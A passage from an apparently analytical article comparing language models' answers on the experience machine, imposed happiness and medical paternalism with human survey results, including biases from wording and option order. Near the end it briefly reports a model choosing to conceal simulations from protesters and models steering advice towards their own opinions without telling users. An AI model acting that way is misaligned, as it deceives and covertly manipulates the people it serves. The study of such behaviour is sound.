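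Some of the models' reasons are also overstated. GPT-5.5 wrote that Nozick's case "shows" that well-being requires more than pleasurable experiences, and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote that it "demonstrates" something similar, but philosophers still dispute whether it does. Grok 4.3 added that most people value actual experiences over artificial ones. That is true of the classic offer, but majorities have preferred the machine in several other versions, and a majority preference would not settle what is best for a person. Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 were more careful. Claude made its conclusion conditional on well-being including truth, agency and authentic connection, and Kimi acknowledged that a purely hedonistic theory would give the opposite answer.

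### Eleven refusals and the human baseline

Eleven refusals out of eleven is weak evidence that models refuse more often than Weijers's students, 84% of whom chose reality. If each answer independently had an 84% chance of being a refusal, the chance of eleven refusals would be about 15% (0.84^11). With the 71% refusal rate that Hindriks and Douven found for their short description of the machine, it would be about 2%.

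The table repeats the calculation for each poll and for both combined, using four human surveys. The figure for philosophers includes only those who answered yes or no.

| Human survey | Share refusing | Chance of 5 out of 5 | Chance of 6 out of 6 | Chance of 11 out of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhilPapers, 2020, philosophers | 85% | 44% | 38% | 17% |
| Weijers, 2012, students, Nozick's 1974 offer | 84% | 42% | 35% | 15% |
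| Hindriks and Douven, 2018, short description | 71% | 18% | 13% | 2% |
| Weijers, 2018, US online workers, own good | 58% | 7% | 4% | under 1% |

The LessWrong poll used the philosophers' questions, so it compares most naturally with the first row. Five philosophers picked at random from those who said yes or no would all refuse 44% of the time, so it is unremarkable that five models did. The Opper question is closest to the one in the last row, because Weijers also asked his online workers what would be best for themselves. Six refusals would be fairly surprising at the rate in that row. However, Weijers promised a machine that always works and a life vastly more enjoyable than the ordinary one, while Opper promised neither. This could explain much of the difference in the answers.

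The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on how often models accept. If the true acceptance rate is *r*, the chance of eleven refusals in a row is (1 − *r*)¹¹, which falls below 5% once *r* exceeds about 24%. Eleven refusals are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any acceptance rate from zero to about 24%, including the 16% rate among Weijers's students. The Opper poll alone would allow a rate of up to 39%.

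Even these limits are too narrow, because the calculation treats the eleven models' answers as independent. Eight of the models come from four developers, two from each: GPT-4o and GPT-5.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8; Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash; Grok-2 and Grok 4.3. All eleven probably learned from overlapping text, in which philosophers discuss the machine at length and usually argue for refusing it. The six in the Opper debate could also read one another's arguments. Nobody has measured how much these connections affect the answers, but the effect could be large. If the eleven answers carried only as much information as four independent ones, the upper limit on the acceptance rate would rise from 24% to 53%.

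The polls also recorded only one answer per model, so they don't show whether a model's answers vary. Eleven refusals could occur if most models always refuse and a few always accept, or if every model sometimes accepts. A particular model would answer consistently in the first case but not in the second, and only repeated questioning could distinguish them.

The polls don't cover the newest models. The five models in the LessWrong post are several generations old, and the six in the Opper poll have newer successors or competitors.

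### Agreement on other questions

The five models' unanimous "no" to the machine was an ordinary result in the LessWrong poll, because they agreed on most questions. If hedged answers and stated leanings count as positions, all five gave the same answer to 24 of the 40 questions. They all favored compatibilism about free will, physicalism about the mind and moral realism, and all said they would divert a trolley to save five people even though it would kill one.

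The five models split on other well-known puzzles, usually four to one. Only GPT-4o answered that it would push the man off the footbridge, and only GPT-4o answered that a person scanned, destroyed and rebuilt elsewhere by a teletransporter would have died. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave behind a smaller prize in a second box. Gemini 1.5 chose both boxes, and the other four chose only the closed one. The models divided most on the theory of right action. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose virtue ethics, DeepSeek-R1 chose deontology, Grok-2 chose consequentialism, and Gemini 1.5 chose a mixture. All five still refused the experience machine, so that refusal does not depend on one ethical theory.

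David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, gave the same survey to a variety of models. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* summarises his results but gives no separate result for the experience machine. Freeborn found that most models gave similar answers even to questions that divide philosophers, and said they tend to "compress the disagreement space". He was surprised to find this even among models marketed as ideologically different, such as Claude and Grok. Models were also more likely than philosophers to favour veganism or vegetarianism over eating meat. In the LessWrong poll, three of the five models favoured veganism or vegetarianism, while Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2 chose omnivorism.

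If models compress disagreement in this way, they may share the philosophers' majority view but have no counterpart to the 13% who would enter the machine. Eleven answers are too few to test this, because about one in six random samples of eleven philosophers who said yes or no would include nobody who would enter. Freeborn is cautious about calling the models' answers beliefs, because models often play a role suggested by the prompt and may change position when pressed in conversation.

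He also found that the models' answers tended to match clusters of views common among effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. *The AIs seem like EAs*, another informal test, reached a similar result with two prompts, one about giving money away and one about choosing a moral career. In May 2026 its author added a warning that the results were more sensitive to the prompt than they first appeared. Each poll on the experience machine used a single prompt, so its results could also be more sensitive to the prompt than they appear.

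A larger test by The Economist found more variety. The magazine gave 25 models the World Values Survey, which has recorded people's moral and social attitudes since 1981, to "shed light on" the models' values (quoted in Why Evolution Is True, *More biases of AI models*, 2026). It then placed each model on a map with two axes, one running from traditional, religious values to secular ones and the other from survival and collective needs to self-expression and individualism. The investor Tunguz (2026) reports that most of the models fell in the self-expression half but were "far apart" within the map. DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, both from the same company, were at opposite ends of the traditional–secular axis. Grok was separate from the other models, on the traditional side.

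These results can be reconciled with Freeborn's, because models can be close together compared with the whole range of human societies and still differ noticeably from one another. *Measuring the social, ethical, and political values of different AI models*, a post on the blog Condensed concepts that reproduces the magazine's charts, includes the line "AI models' values are very different from most people's". On the classic experience machine, however, the models and most human respondents give the same answer.

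A model's position on such a map is a poor guide to its answers elsewhere. Tunguz describes GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 as "near-twins" on the World Values Survey, but in the LessWrong poll they disagreed about the footbridge, the teletransporter, the nature of time and the best ethical theory. Grok stood apart on the map but refused the machine in both polls, as did all the other models. Models whose stated values differ in other respects therefore agree about the machine, which makes it less likely that a shared political or cultural outlook explains all the refusals. The models could still have learned this answer from the same sources.

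The language of a poll may affect the answers more than the choice of model. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu repeatedly asked GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama 260 World Values Survey questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They found large differences in both the spread and the average of the answers, which clustered by language more than by model. Both polls on the experience machine were in English, so asking the same eleven models in Chinese might test their agreement more than asking eleven more models in English.

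## Experiments that change the wording

No published study appears to have given a language model the reversed machine, the choice on behalf of a stranger or the experience pill, so nobody knows whether the changes of wording that shifted people's answers by tens of percentage points also affect models. The closest evidence comes from experiments on other moral questions, where models often responded to changes in a question's form but not to changes in its meaning.

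### Small edits that change the meaning

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models respond differently when changing a few words alters what a moral question is about. An earlier study had found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. Schröder and colleagues reworded 30 of those scenarios, keeping most of the words but changing the meaning. For example, a person who cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him" in the original did so "to shave him" in the new version.

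Each of 374 American adults rated either the original or the reworded scenarios, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur rated both sets, ten times each. Centaur is a version of Llama further trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. People and models read the same instructions, including a warning that strange wordings were not errors.

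| Rater | Correlation with people, original items | Correlation with people, reworded items | Correlation between the rater's own original and reworded ratings | Average shift after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

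The models agreed almost perfectly with people on the original items but much less on the reworded ones, mainly because the models' ratings changed too little with the wording. People rated a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners 2.6 on average, and a campaign to release rightfully convicted ones −1.35. GPT-4o-mini rated them 3.86 and 3.81.

The result is less clear for Llama and Centaur, whose ratings shifted more than half as far as people's did. The correlation between their original and reworded ratings was not significantly stronger than people's after correction for multiple comparisons. Some of the reworded items, such as an offer to help an elderly neighbour paint his dog, are merely odd and have no obvious right rating. All four models are old, and current ones may well be more sensitive to the wording of such items.

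Still, replacing the experience machine with a pill is a similar edit. Much of the description can stay the same, but the person who takes the pill remains in contact with the world. A model that relies on the resemblance between the two texts would give the same answer for both. Schröder and colleagues' results are also a reason to be cautious about the polls in which eleven models refused the machine. A model can agree with most people about the classic offer and still disagree with them about versions that appear less often in its training data.

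### "No" and doing nothing

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared moral advice from GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with people's answers. The first study gave the models and 285 Americans from a representative sample 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). In the dilemmas, the models showed a stronger preference for inaction, known as omission bias, than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule.

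The second study, with 474 new participants, rewrote the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. The third, with 491 participants, used everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". The models again favoured inaction, and they also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. A fourth study compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found both biases in the chatbot version but not in the version without post-training.

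404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that reversing the question changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the four models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points. People chose to help others about half the time, whether helping required a change of course or meant carrying on as before. The models also chose to help about half the time when it required a change of course, but 99.25% of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before.

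These biases are a problem for both polls on the experience machine. A "no" to plugging in could reflect a preference for reality, a bias toward answering "no", or a bias toward doing nothing. In the Opper debate, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also referred to "no" as option B, so it was probably listed second.

The yes–no bias that Cheung and colleagues measured is probably too small to explain eleven refusals by itself. If a model were otherwise equally likely to answer "yes" or "no", a gap of 33.7 points between the two forms of the question would raise its "no" rate from 50% to about 67%. At that rate, eleven independent answers would all be "no" only about 1% of the time. But omission bias could raise that rate further, and the eleven answers were probably not independent.

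De Brigard's reversed machine would help to show whether a model that refuses to plug in puts reality first or merely favours inaction. In his story the reader is already connected, so doing nothing means staying in the machine. A model that puts reality first should choose to leave, while one that merely favours inaction should stay.

The nearest evidence on how models would respond comes from *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), which repeats a classic experiment on status quo bias. Twenty-four simulated agents divided a safety budget between highways and cars. They chose from the same four allocations in four scenarios, each presenting a different allocation as the current one. The agents showed a considerable preference for the current allocation, though this preference was weaker in GPT-4o than in the other models. This makes it plausible that models would also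 favour staying in a machine they were already in, but dividing a budget is a very different decision from choosing how to spend a whole life.

### Order, labels and the word "yes"

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments did not hold up, because the way those studies presented the options had biased their results.

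Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, measured such effects separately. He put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 1.35 million trials. Some questions asked whether the model approved of an action and others asked whether it opposed the action, with "yes" printed either before or after "no". He then repeated the test with the neutral labels A and B.

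The method relies on comparing pairs of questions. Let *p₊* be the probability that a model endorses a course of action when "yes" is the endorsing answer, and *p₋* the probability when "no" is. Then

- *p₊ + p₋ − 1* estimates the model's stance, from −1 (always against) to +1 (always in favour);
- *p₊ − p₋* estimates the pull of the wording, and is zero for a model that answers both forms consistently.

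Suppose a model nearly always answers "no", so that it accepts the experience machine in 5% of replies to "Would you enter?" and in 95% of replies to "Would you turn it down?". Its stance is 0 and the pull of the wording is −0.90. A researcher who asked only "Would you enter?", the usual question, would report that the model overwhelmingly refuses the machine.

Huang found a bias of that size toward "no" in a recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. With reasoning switched off and "yes" listed first, the bias was −0.91, though he notes that this estimate rests on incomplete data. On average, the model answered "no" at least 91% of the time, whether the question was about approving or opposing. Most of the bias (−0.70) came from the word itself, and the rest came from a preference for the option printed last. With reasoning switched on, the overall bias shrank to about −0.21.

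Some newer models have a bias that reversing the question does not reveal. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a pull of only −0.08 in the yes/no test, but with neutral labels it leaned by 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed, regardless of which letter meant agreement or where that letter appeared. The tendency to say "no" that Cheung and colleagues found in 2025 is therefore not a reliable guide to current models. When Huang tested GPT-5.5 without reasoning, it had a small lean of 0.10 towards affirming, which does not explain its "no" vote in the Opper debate.

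Huang never changed the stories themselves, so his experiment shows how models respond to irrelevant changes and says nothing about relevant ones.

### Findings that depended on one prompt

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, asked two OpenAI models 1,000 times each whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem. GPT-4o answered "yes" 41.5% of the time, while o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, did so 99.2% of the time. This looked like evidence that better reasoning makes models more willing to sacrifice one person to save several.

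In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the test with four prompts instead of one. The original prompt named the trolley problem without describing it and asked "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o answered "yes" in 14% of replies and gave no clear answer in 69%. The "yes" rate rose to 100% when Himmelreich described the scenario, and to 99% when he asked instead whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. The apparent difference between the models had come largely from GPT-4o's tendency to avoid giving users advice.

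The models still disagreed on some questions after rewording. In the footbridge case, GPT-4o did not endorse pushing under any of the four prompts, while o3-mini answered "yes" 2% of the time under the original prompt and 71% of the time when the prompt described the scenario. GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" to the trolley question even in a version that swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no".

The prompt in *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* also named the experience machine without describing it. All five models answered, but a full description might have changed their answers.

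Himmelreich also found that GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original trolley prompt 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 but 14% nine days later, with the same model version and settings. He suspects that OpenAI changed the software it runs around the model. A drift of 16 points would be two thirds as large as the difference between people's answers about the machine and the pill.

The informal test in which leading models seemed to answer like effective altruists shows the same problem on a smaller scale. In May 2026 its author asked ten model configurations, "If you had some money to give away, where would you give it?" Five gave effective altruist answers. The author's mother then asked the free versions of three chatbots what they would "do with" the money, and effective altruism had less influence on their answers. Most of the difference seemed to come from the free version of ChatGPT, but her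 wording also weakened the effect when the author tried it on a stronger setting. Other people still found traces of effective altruism when they asked about Jewish and Muslim charitable duties. The original finding was therefore partly right, but relying on one prompt had exaggerated its strength and generality.

### Testing models with the human wordings

A direct test would give models the exact texts that people read and vary the form of the question separately from its content. The simplest version uses Hindriks and Douven's descriptions of the machine and the pill. For each description, one question asks about accepting the offer and another about turning it down, and each question is presented with the options in both orders, which makes eight prompts. Collecting 100 fresh replies to each prompt gives 800 per model.

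Himmelreich's results suggest mixing the machine and pill prompts on the same day, repeating the whole test on a later date, and counting non-answers separately. Huang's results suggest adding one version with neutral labels and another without printed options, where the model answers freely and a second model classifies its decision. In his free-text test, 97.5% of replies contained a clear decision, and two classifying models agreed on 99.3% of the replies both scored.

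The result can be a single number, the model's shift minus the human shift:

*excess shift = (model's pill % − model's machine %) − (people's pill % − people's machine %)*

Among people, 29% accepted the machine and 53% accepted the pill, so the second bracket is 24 percentage points. The models in this table are hypothetical.

| Hypothetical model | Accepts machine | Accepts pill | Model's shift | Excess shift |
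|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | −24 |
| Moves less than people | 10% | 20% | +10 | −14 |
| Matches people | 29% | 53% | +24 | 0 |
| Moves as far, from a higher start | 60% | 84% | +24 | 0 |
| Moves further than people | 10% | 90% | +80 | +56 |
| Moves the opposite way | 30% | 20% | −10 | −34 |

Two very different models can both score zero, so researchers would need to report the acceptance rates alongside the score. With 400 replies per scenario, the model's shift would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The human figure may be less precise. If each human group had 100 members, for example, the 24-point difference would have a margin of about 13 points.

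The same calculation works for other pairs of human surveys. The answers of Weijers's students shifted by about 38 points between Nozick's offer and the case of the stranger with a divided life, so a model whose answers stayed the same would score −38.

### What each outcome would mean

A score of −24 from a model that always refuses could reflect a consistent view. Someone who thinks happiness should be a response to what actually happens in life has a reason to refuse both the machine and the pill. But if a model's only stated reason for both refusals were loss of contact with reality, that would not explain its refusal of the pill well.

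The model could also be repeating what it has read about Nozick's thought experiment. To test this, researchers could describe the same choice in unfamiliar terms, without the tank, the neuropsychologists or any of his examples. They could also keep his wording but make the real life a prison sentence, a change that led most of De Brigard's students to choose the machine. A model with a settled view should give the same answer to the disguised version. It should change its answer to the prison version, unless it values reality above almost any amount of happiness. A model that is matching familiar text is more likely to change its answer to the disguised version and keep it for the prison version.

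Third, the model may respond to the change, but its acceptance rate may be too close to 0% for the response to show. Replacing the machine with the pill multiplied people's odds of accepting by about 2.8. If a model accepted the machine 1% of the time and its odds rose by the same factor, it would accept the pill only 2.7% of the time. Its excess shift would be about −22, almost the same as for a model that ignored the change.

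*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports a case in which wording changed a model's probabilities but not its choices. The study described the same choice between a certain and a risky option in terms of either gains or losses, which usually changes people's willingness to take risks. In an edited version of the task, the model chose the certain option all 1,000 times. Yet describing the outcomes as losses lowered the probability it gave to the risky option by 14 points with one order of options and by 7 with the other. Where a developer makes such probabilities available, researchers should record them along with the answers. They could also add versions of the offer on which the model is almost evenly divided, since Huang found that wording had the most effect in such cases.

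If the order of the options causes part of the difference between a model's answers about the machine and the pill, that part is noise, and people's reasons for preferring the pill can't explain it. Suppose a model accepts either the machine or the pill 40% of the time when acceptance is listed first and 15% when it is listed second. A careless study that listed acceptance second for the machine and first for the pill would find a 25-point shift and conclude that the model closely resembles people. If the study used both orders equally often for each scenario, it would find no shift.

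A large positive score would be harder to interpret. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4 reproduced between 73% and 81% of the main effects in dozens of published psychology experiments. Models also often produced larger effects than people did, and showed effects where the original studies had found none. A model that accepts the pill far more readily than the machine might therefore be exaggerating a human tendency, or it might equally be responding more consistently than people do to the fact that the pill preserves contact with the world.

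Even a score of zero would leave the cause unclear, because contact with reality and familiarity with pills could each explain the human shift. A model has never taken a pill, but it has learned from the writing of people who have, so it could reproduce that shift for either reason. A third scenario, such as a pill that puts its user into a fully simulated life, could separate the two explanations. Acceptance should stay near the level for the ordinary pill if familiarity with pills matters most, but fall towards the level for the machine if contact with reality does. Researchers would also have to put this scenario to people, because Hindriks and Douven's two percentages don't provide a human baseline for it.

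## Happiness imposed without consent

In a handful of informal polls, language models almost always refused to make people happy by force. Surveys about plugging into an experience machine don't give a human baseline, because nobody asked respondents about forcing anyone else into one. Closer comparisons come from research on mood-enhancing drugs, on whom people call happy, and on how doctors choose between a patient's wishes and a patient's welfare.

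### Connecting people to a machine

Suppose a government connects its citizens to experience machines while they sleep, without asking them. This leaves them with false beliefs about almost everything and cuts them off from their real work and friends. If nobody can leave, the decision is also irreversible. A government that forced its citizens into the machines while they were awake would not deceive them at first, but it would if the machines then erased their memory of being forced, as Nozick's 1989 version does.

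Later approval answers only some of these objections. People inside would probably be glad of their lives, but they would wrongly believe those lives were real. Approval means more from someone who knows the truth, can still leave, and has decided that the loss of reality is worth it. Even so, the government acted before anyone agreed. Nearly half the students who read De Brigard's neutral version chose to stay in the machine, but nobody asked them whether it would have been right to connect them on purpose.

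People seem willing to call a deceived person happy. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, described a man who feels cheerful and satisfied only because he doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. Participants rated him before and after they learned of the deception. *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, by Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, reports that his feelings dominated the ratings on every term, though the deception affected ratings of "doing well" and "good life" more than "happy". Two further experiments paired good and bad feelings with good and bad circumstances. Circumstances had a sizeable effect, but a much smaller one than feelings.

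Bronsteen and colleagues found a similar pattern in their two experiments. In one, participants read about a painter called Richard and rated, from 1 to 7, how well his life went for him. The researchers varied his happiness, his fame and whether he had ever wanted to paint. All three affected the ratings, and happiness had an especially strong effect.

Other studies reached different conclusions about how far happiness differs from well-being. The Brains Blog's *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* (2009) describes an earlier experiment by Haybron in which people judged that a deluded man was happy but lacked well-being. It also reports that Sven Nyholm got the opposite sort of result using stories about morally good behaviour, which suggests that "happy" is partly a moral term. Reuter, Messerli and Barlassina, in *Not more than a feeling*, concluded from two studies that people call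 someone happy if and only if that person feels good most of the time. Most people would probably call the citizens in the machines happy. They could still think that the government had wronged those citizens, but none of these experiments tested that.

The closest poll of models is Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, in which four models had to choose between locking every human into a simulation pod and preventing anyone from using the pods. People in the pods would live good lives and never discover that their world was simulated. All four models chose the ban. A preference for inaction or for the last option could have contributed, since the ban would leave life as it is and was listed second. Both options were coercive. GPT-5.5 wrote that voluntary use might change the moral balance, and Claude Opus 4.7 noted that a ban would violate the autonomy of willing users. All four models objected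 to both the coercion and the illusion, so we can't tell from their votes which objection mattered more.

Two other polls involved no illusion. In another *AI Roundtable Debate* from Opper, all six models refused to end all human suffering by permanently removing free will. Opper's *AI Roundtable Open Debate* used a Japanese prompt about an AI whose mission is to maximise human happiness. The AI could give everyone a happy life without conflict or want, but only by cutting their free will by 50% and making them follow its advice. All six models refused this too, so attachment to reality can't explain all of the models' refusals. However, losing free will is much worse than missing one chance to consent, because someone who unknowingly swallows a pleasant drug can still make decisions the next day.

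Some models also disputed that forced happiness is happiness. Claude Opus 4 wrote, in Japanese, that it does not deserve the name, although the prompt stipulated that people would be happy. If a student had given this answer in a survey, Weijers might have classed it as imaginative resistance. The answer also conflicts with how Reuter and colleagues found people ordinarily use the word "happiness".

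The Japanese prompt added a minority who would rather be free than happy. Gemini 3.1 Pro first proposed "freedom zones" for them, with everyone else living in the managed society. After reading Claude Opus 4's argument that the resistance pointed to a flaw in the plan, Gemini withdrew the idea because the zones would still leave the majority with half their free will. GPT-5.4 warned that such zones would make freedom an exception to a general rule of control.

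### Drugging a population

In *The Happy State*, Corjescu imagines a government that gives its citizens two free pills a day, one for nutrition and one for happiness and contentment. This is only an offer if people can refuse the second pill, but the state would be imposing happiness if it forced them to take it or secretly added the drug to the water supply.

Drugged citizens still experience the real world, but their feelings may not fit it. A man might know his daughter has died and yet feel serene at her funeral. Daily doses are reversible in principle, but people kept content by the drug may never want to stop. Because the drug causes their contentment, their approval while taking it is poor evidence. It would be better to ask them once the drug has worn off and they are free to refuse the next dose. Approval then would largely answer the worry about loss of self, but the earlier secret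 dosing would still have been dishonest.

Worries about authenticity are common even about drugs that people choose to take. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for psychological enhancements*, ran four studies on whether young, healthy people would take drugs to enhance their social, emotional and cognitive traits. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists the 19 traits that people rated by how fundamental they are to personal identity. Mood ranked fourth, after kindness, empathy and self-confidence, and well above concentration and memory. People were most reluctant to enhance the most fundamental traits, and the concern they cited most was authenticity. Framing explained some of this, since the preference for changing less fundamental traits disappeared when advertisements described the drugs as enabling a person's fundamental self instead of enhancing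 it.

Riis and colleagues also found that people's views on whether an enhancement was morally acceptable strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it. So even with voluntary drugs, what people want for themselves poorly predicts what they would allow others. It presumably predicts even less well what they would impose on others, and people who accepted Hindriks and Douven's experience pill may well object to having it added to their tap water.

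Opper's polls address this case only indirectly. In an *AI Roundtable Debate*, Opper had six models compare two dystopias, Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where the state keeps citizens docile with pleasure and a drug called soma, and George Orwell's *1984*. All six called Huxley's world more dangerous. Sonar Pro argued that people give up their freedom without noticing. But the models only had to say which dystopia was worse. In an Opper *AI Roundtable Poll* about adding a drug to the world's water supply to detect diseases in fetuses, all four votes were against, and Sonar Pro cited informed consent. That drug would not make anyone happier, so a model could reject it and still favour mass dosing with a safe drug that did.

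### Editing what people want

Desire editing requires no illusions or lies. A city that didn't want to build houses could alter its homeless residents to love sleeping outdoors, then tell them exactly what it had done. They would have what they wanted and know it was real. The remaining objections are that nobody asked them, the change may be permanent, and the city has replaced the desires they would have used to judge the change.

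Later approval counts least in this case, because the editing itself would make the residents grateful. Their views beforehand would be more informative, since a person can have good reasons to want a desire changed. For example, a smoker might ask a doctor to remove his craving for cigarettes because he already wants to quit.

Still, once the new desires exist, ignoring them can hurt people. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, six models considered a society that genetically engineers slaves to enjoy slavery and despise freedom. None accepted the system. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 would free everyone, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6 would create no new slaves but leave the existing ones enslaved, to spare them the distress of freedom. The models remained split after two rounds of discussion.

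The second group's position resembles the reactive view of desire satisfaction, because it gives weight to existing desires but not to creating new ones. GPT-5.5 replied that the engineered preference is part of the original violation. It would free the slaves and let them choose dependent lives with support. The scenario is an imperfect test of desire editing. The slaves never had other desires to lose, and slavery is so widely condemned that a vote to keep it would have been very surprising.

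Other polls gave models more power over a future society. Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll* cast six models as a superintelligence facing protests against harmless but repugnant simulations. None chose to modify the protesters' minds. Five chose to ignore the protests, and the sixth, Kimi K2.5, chose to hide the simulations from the protesters to spare them distress, a mild deception for their own good. In a separate Opper poll, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted against forcibly synchronising everyone's emotions.

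Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate* asked language models for the fastest and safest way to free all sentient beings from involuntary suffering and unwanted death. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that "Liberation that is coerced is not liberation." Kimi K2.5 ended up favouring a single superintelligence guided by what people would want on reflection, which replaces their actual consent with a prediction. This is weak evidence about either model, because the prompt offered six "pathways" without saying what any of them involved. GPT-5 pointed this out, but most of the other models invented the details.

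Opper gives no dates for the polls in the table, and most of the models in them have newer successors.

| Proposal in the prompt | Models | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Lock everyone in a good simulation, or ban it | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 | 4 of 4 for the ban |
| End suffering by removing free will | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast, Kimi K2.5 | 6 of 6 against |
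| Make everyone happy by halving free will | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, GLM 5, Sonar Reasoning Pro | 6 of 6 against |
| Keep slaves engineered to enjoy slavery | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, GLM 5.2, Kimi K2.6 | 0 for the system, 3 to free everyone, 3 to stop creating slaves but free none |
| Respond to protests as a superintelligence | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast, GLM 5, Kimi K2.5 | 0 to modify minds, 5 to ignore, 1 to conceal |

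### Autonomy against welfare

Models seem to treat autonomy as less absolute in medical cases, where overriding a patient's wishes can be a serious option. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 50 clinical dilemmas to 25 physicians and 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2. Each dilemma offered two medically reasonable recommendations. In one case, the choice was between an involuntary psychiatric hold and discharge, and both the physicians and the models were sharply divided.

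The researchers inferred priorities from these choices. They scored each recommendation +1, 0 or −1 for whether it promoted, left alone or violated each of four values: autonomy, acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm, and justice. They then estimated the weights *w* that best predicted the choices:

*log-odds of choosing the first option = Σ w × (first option's score − second option's score)*

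As a group, the physicians gave autonomy more weight than justice or avoiding harm. Most models had priorities within the range found among individual physicians. The weights depend on how the cases were scored, and other physicians who rescored the cases agreed with the original scores only 70% of the time.

The models differed from the physician panel mainly in how little their answers varied. In a typical case, the physicians split about 18 to 7. Each model answered every case ten times, and 11 of the 12 models gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half the cases. The few inconsistent answers were not concentrated in the cases that divided physicians. A patient who sees several doctors may therefore hear both recommendations, while thousands of patients who consult one model would mostly hear the same one. The models answered in the role of an experienced physician, so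 their recommendations may not reflect the priorities they would express without that role.

*PrinciplismQA* (2025), another test of medical ethics, reports that most models did best on autonomy and justice and often put a patient's wishes or fairness above the best medical outcome. OpenAI's o3 was a partial exception, scoring slightly higher in practical scenarios on acting in the patient's interest (0.824) than on autonomy (0.809). Further training on medical data improved models' scores on acting in the patient's interest.

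In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models an older questionnaire that includes four statements in favour of harming some people for a greater good. One is that political oppression should be used for a short period if nothing else would secure people's happiness. In a sample of 282 people, average agreement with the four statements was 3.31 on a scale from 1 to 7. Eleven models answered consistently, and nine of those scored significantly lower than the human sample, including GPT-4 at 2.04 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 1.53. The published averages combine the statement about oppression with the other three, including one about innocent people dying as collateral damage.

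Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, asked 39 models whether it is acceptable to restrict individual autonomy to improve the welfare of society. Each model answered this together with four other moral questions 161 times, each time choosing from 100 sets of answers that often excluded the set it would have preferred. Seror estimated from these choices that the models were close to neutral, but they opposed restrictions more when they could answer freely. The estimates assume stable preferences, and only seven of the 39 models passed his test for those at the 5% level. The question is also broad, covering seat-belt laws as well as forced happiness.

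A model that opposes paternalism in a questionnaire may still be paternalistic in conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes real conversations in which an assistant repeatedly told users what they "should" and "must" do about spending, dating, careers and drug use, without asking about their values. The users had often asked for its permission, so this is far from coercion. Pradhan and colleagues describe a less visible problem, in which models steer their advice towards their own opinions without telling the user.

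### Severe depression and constant pain

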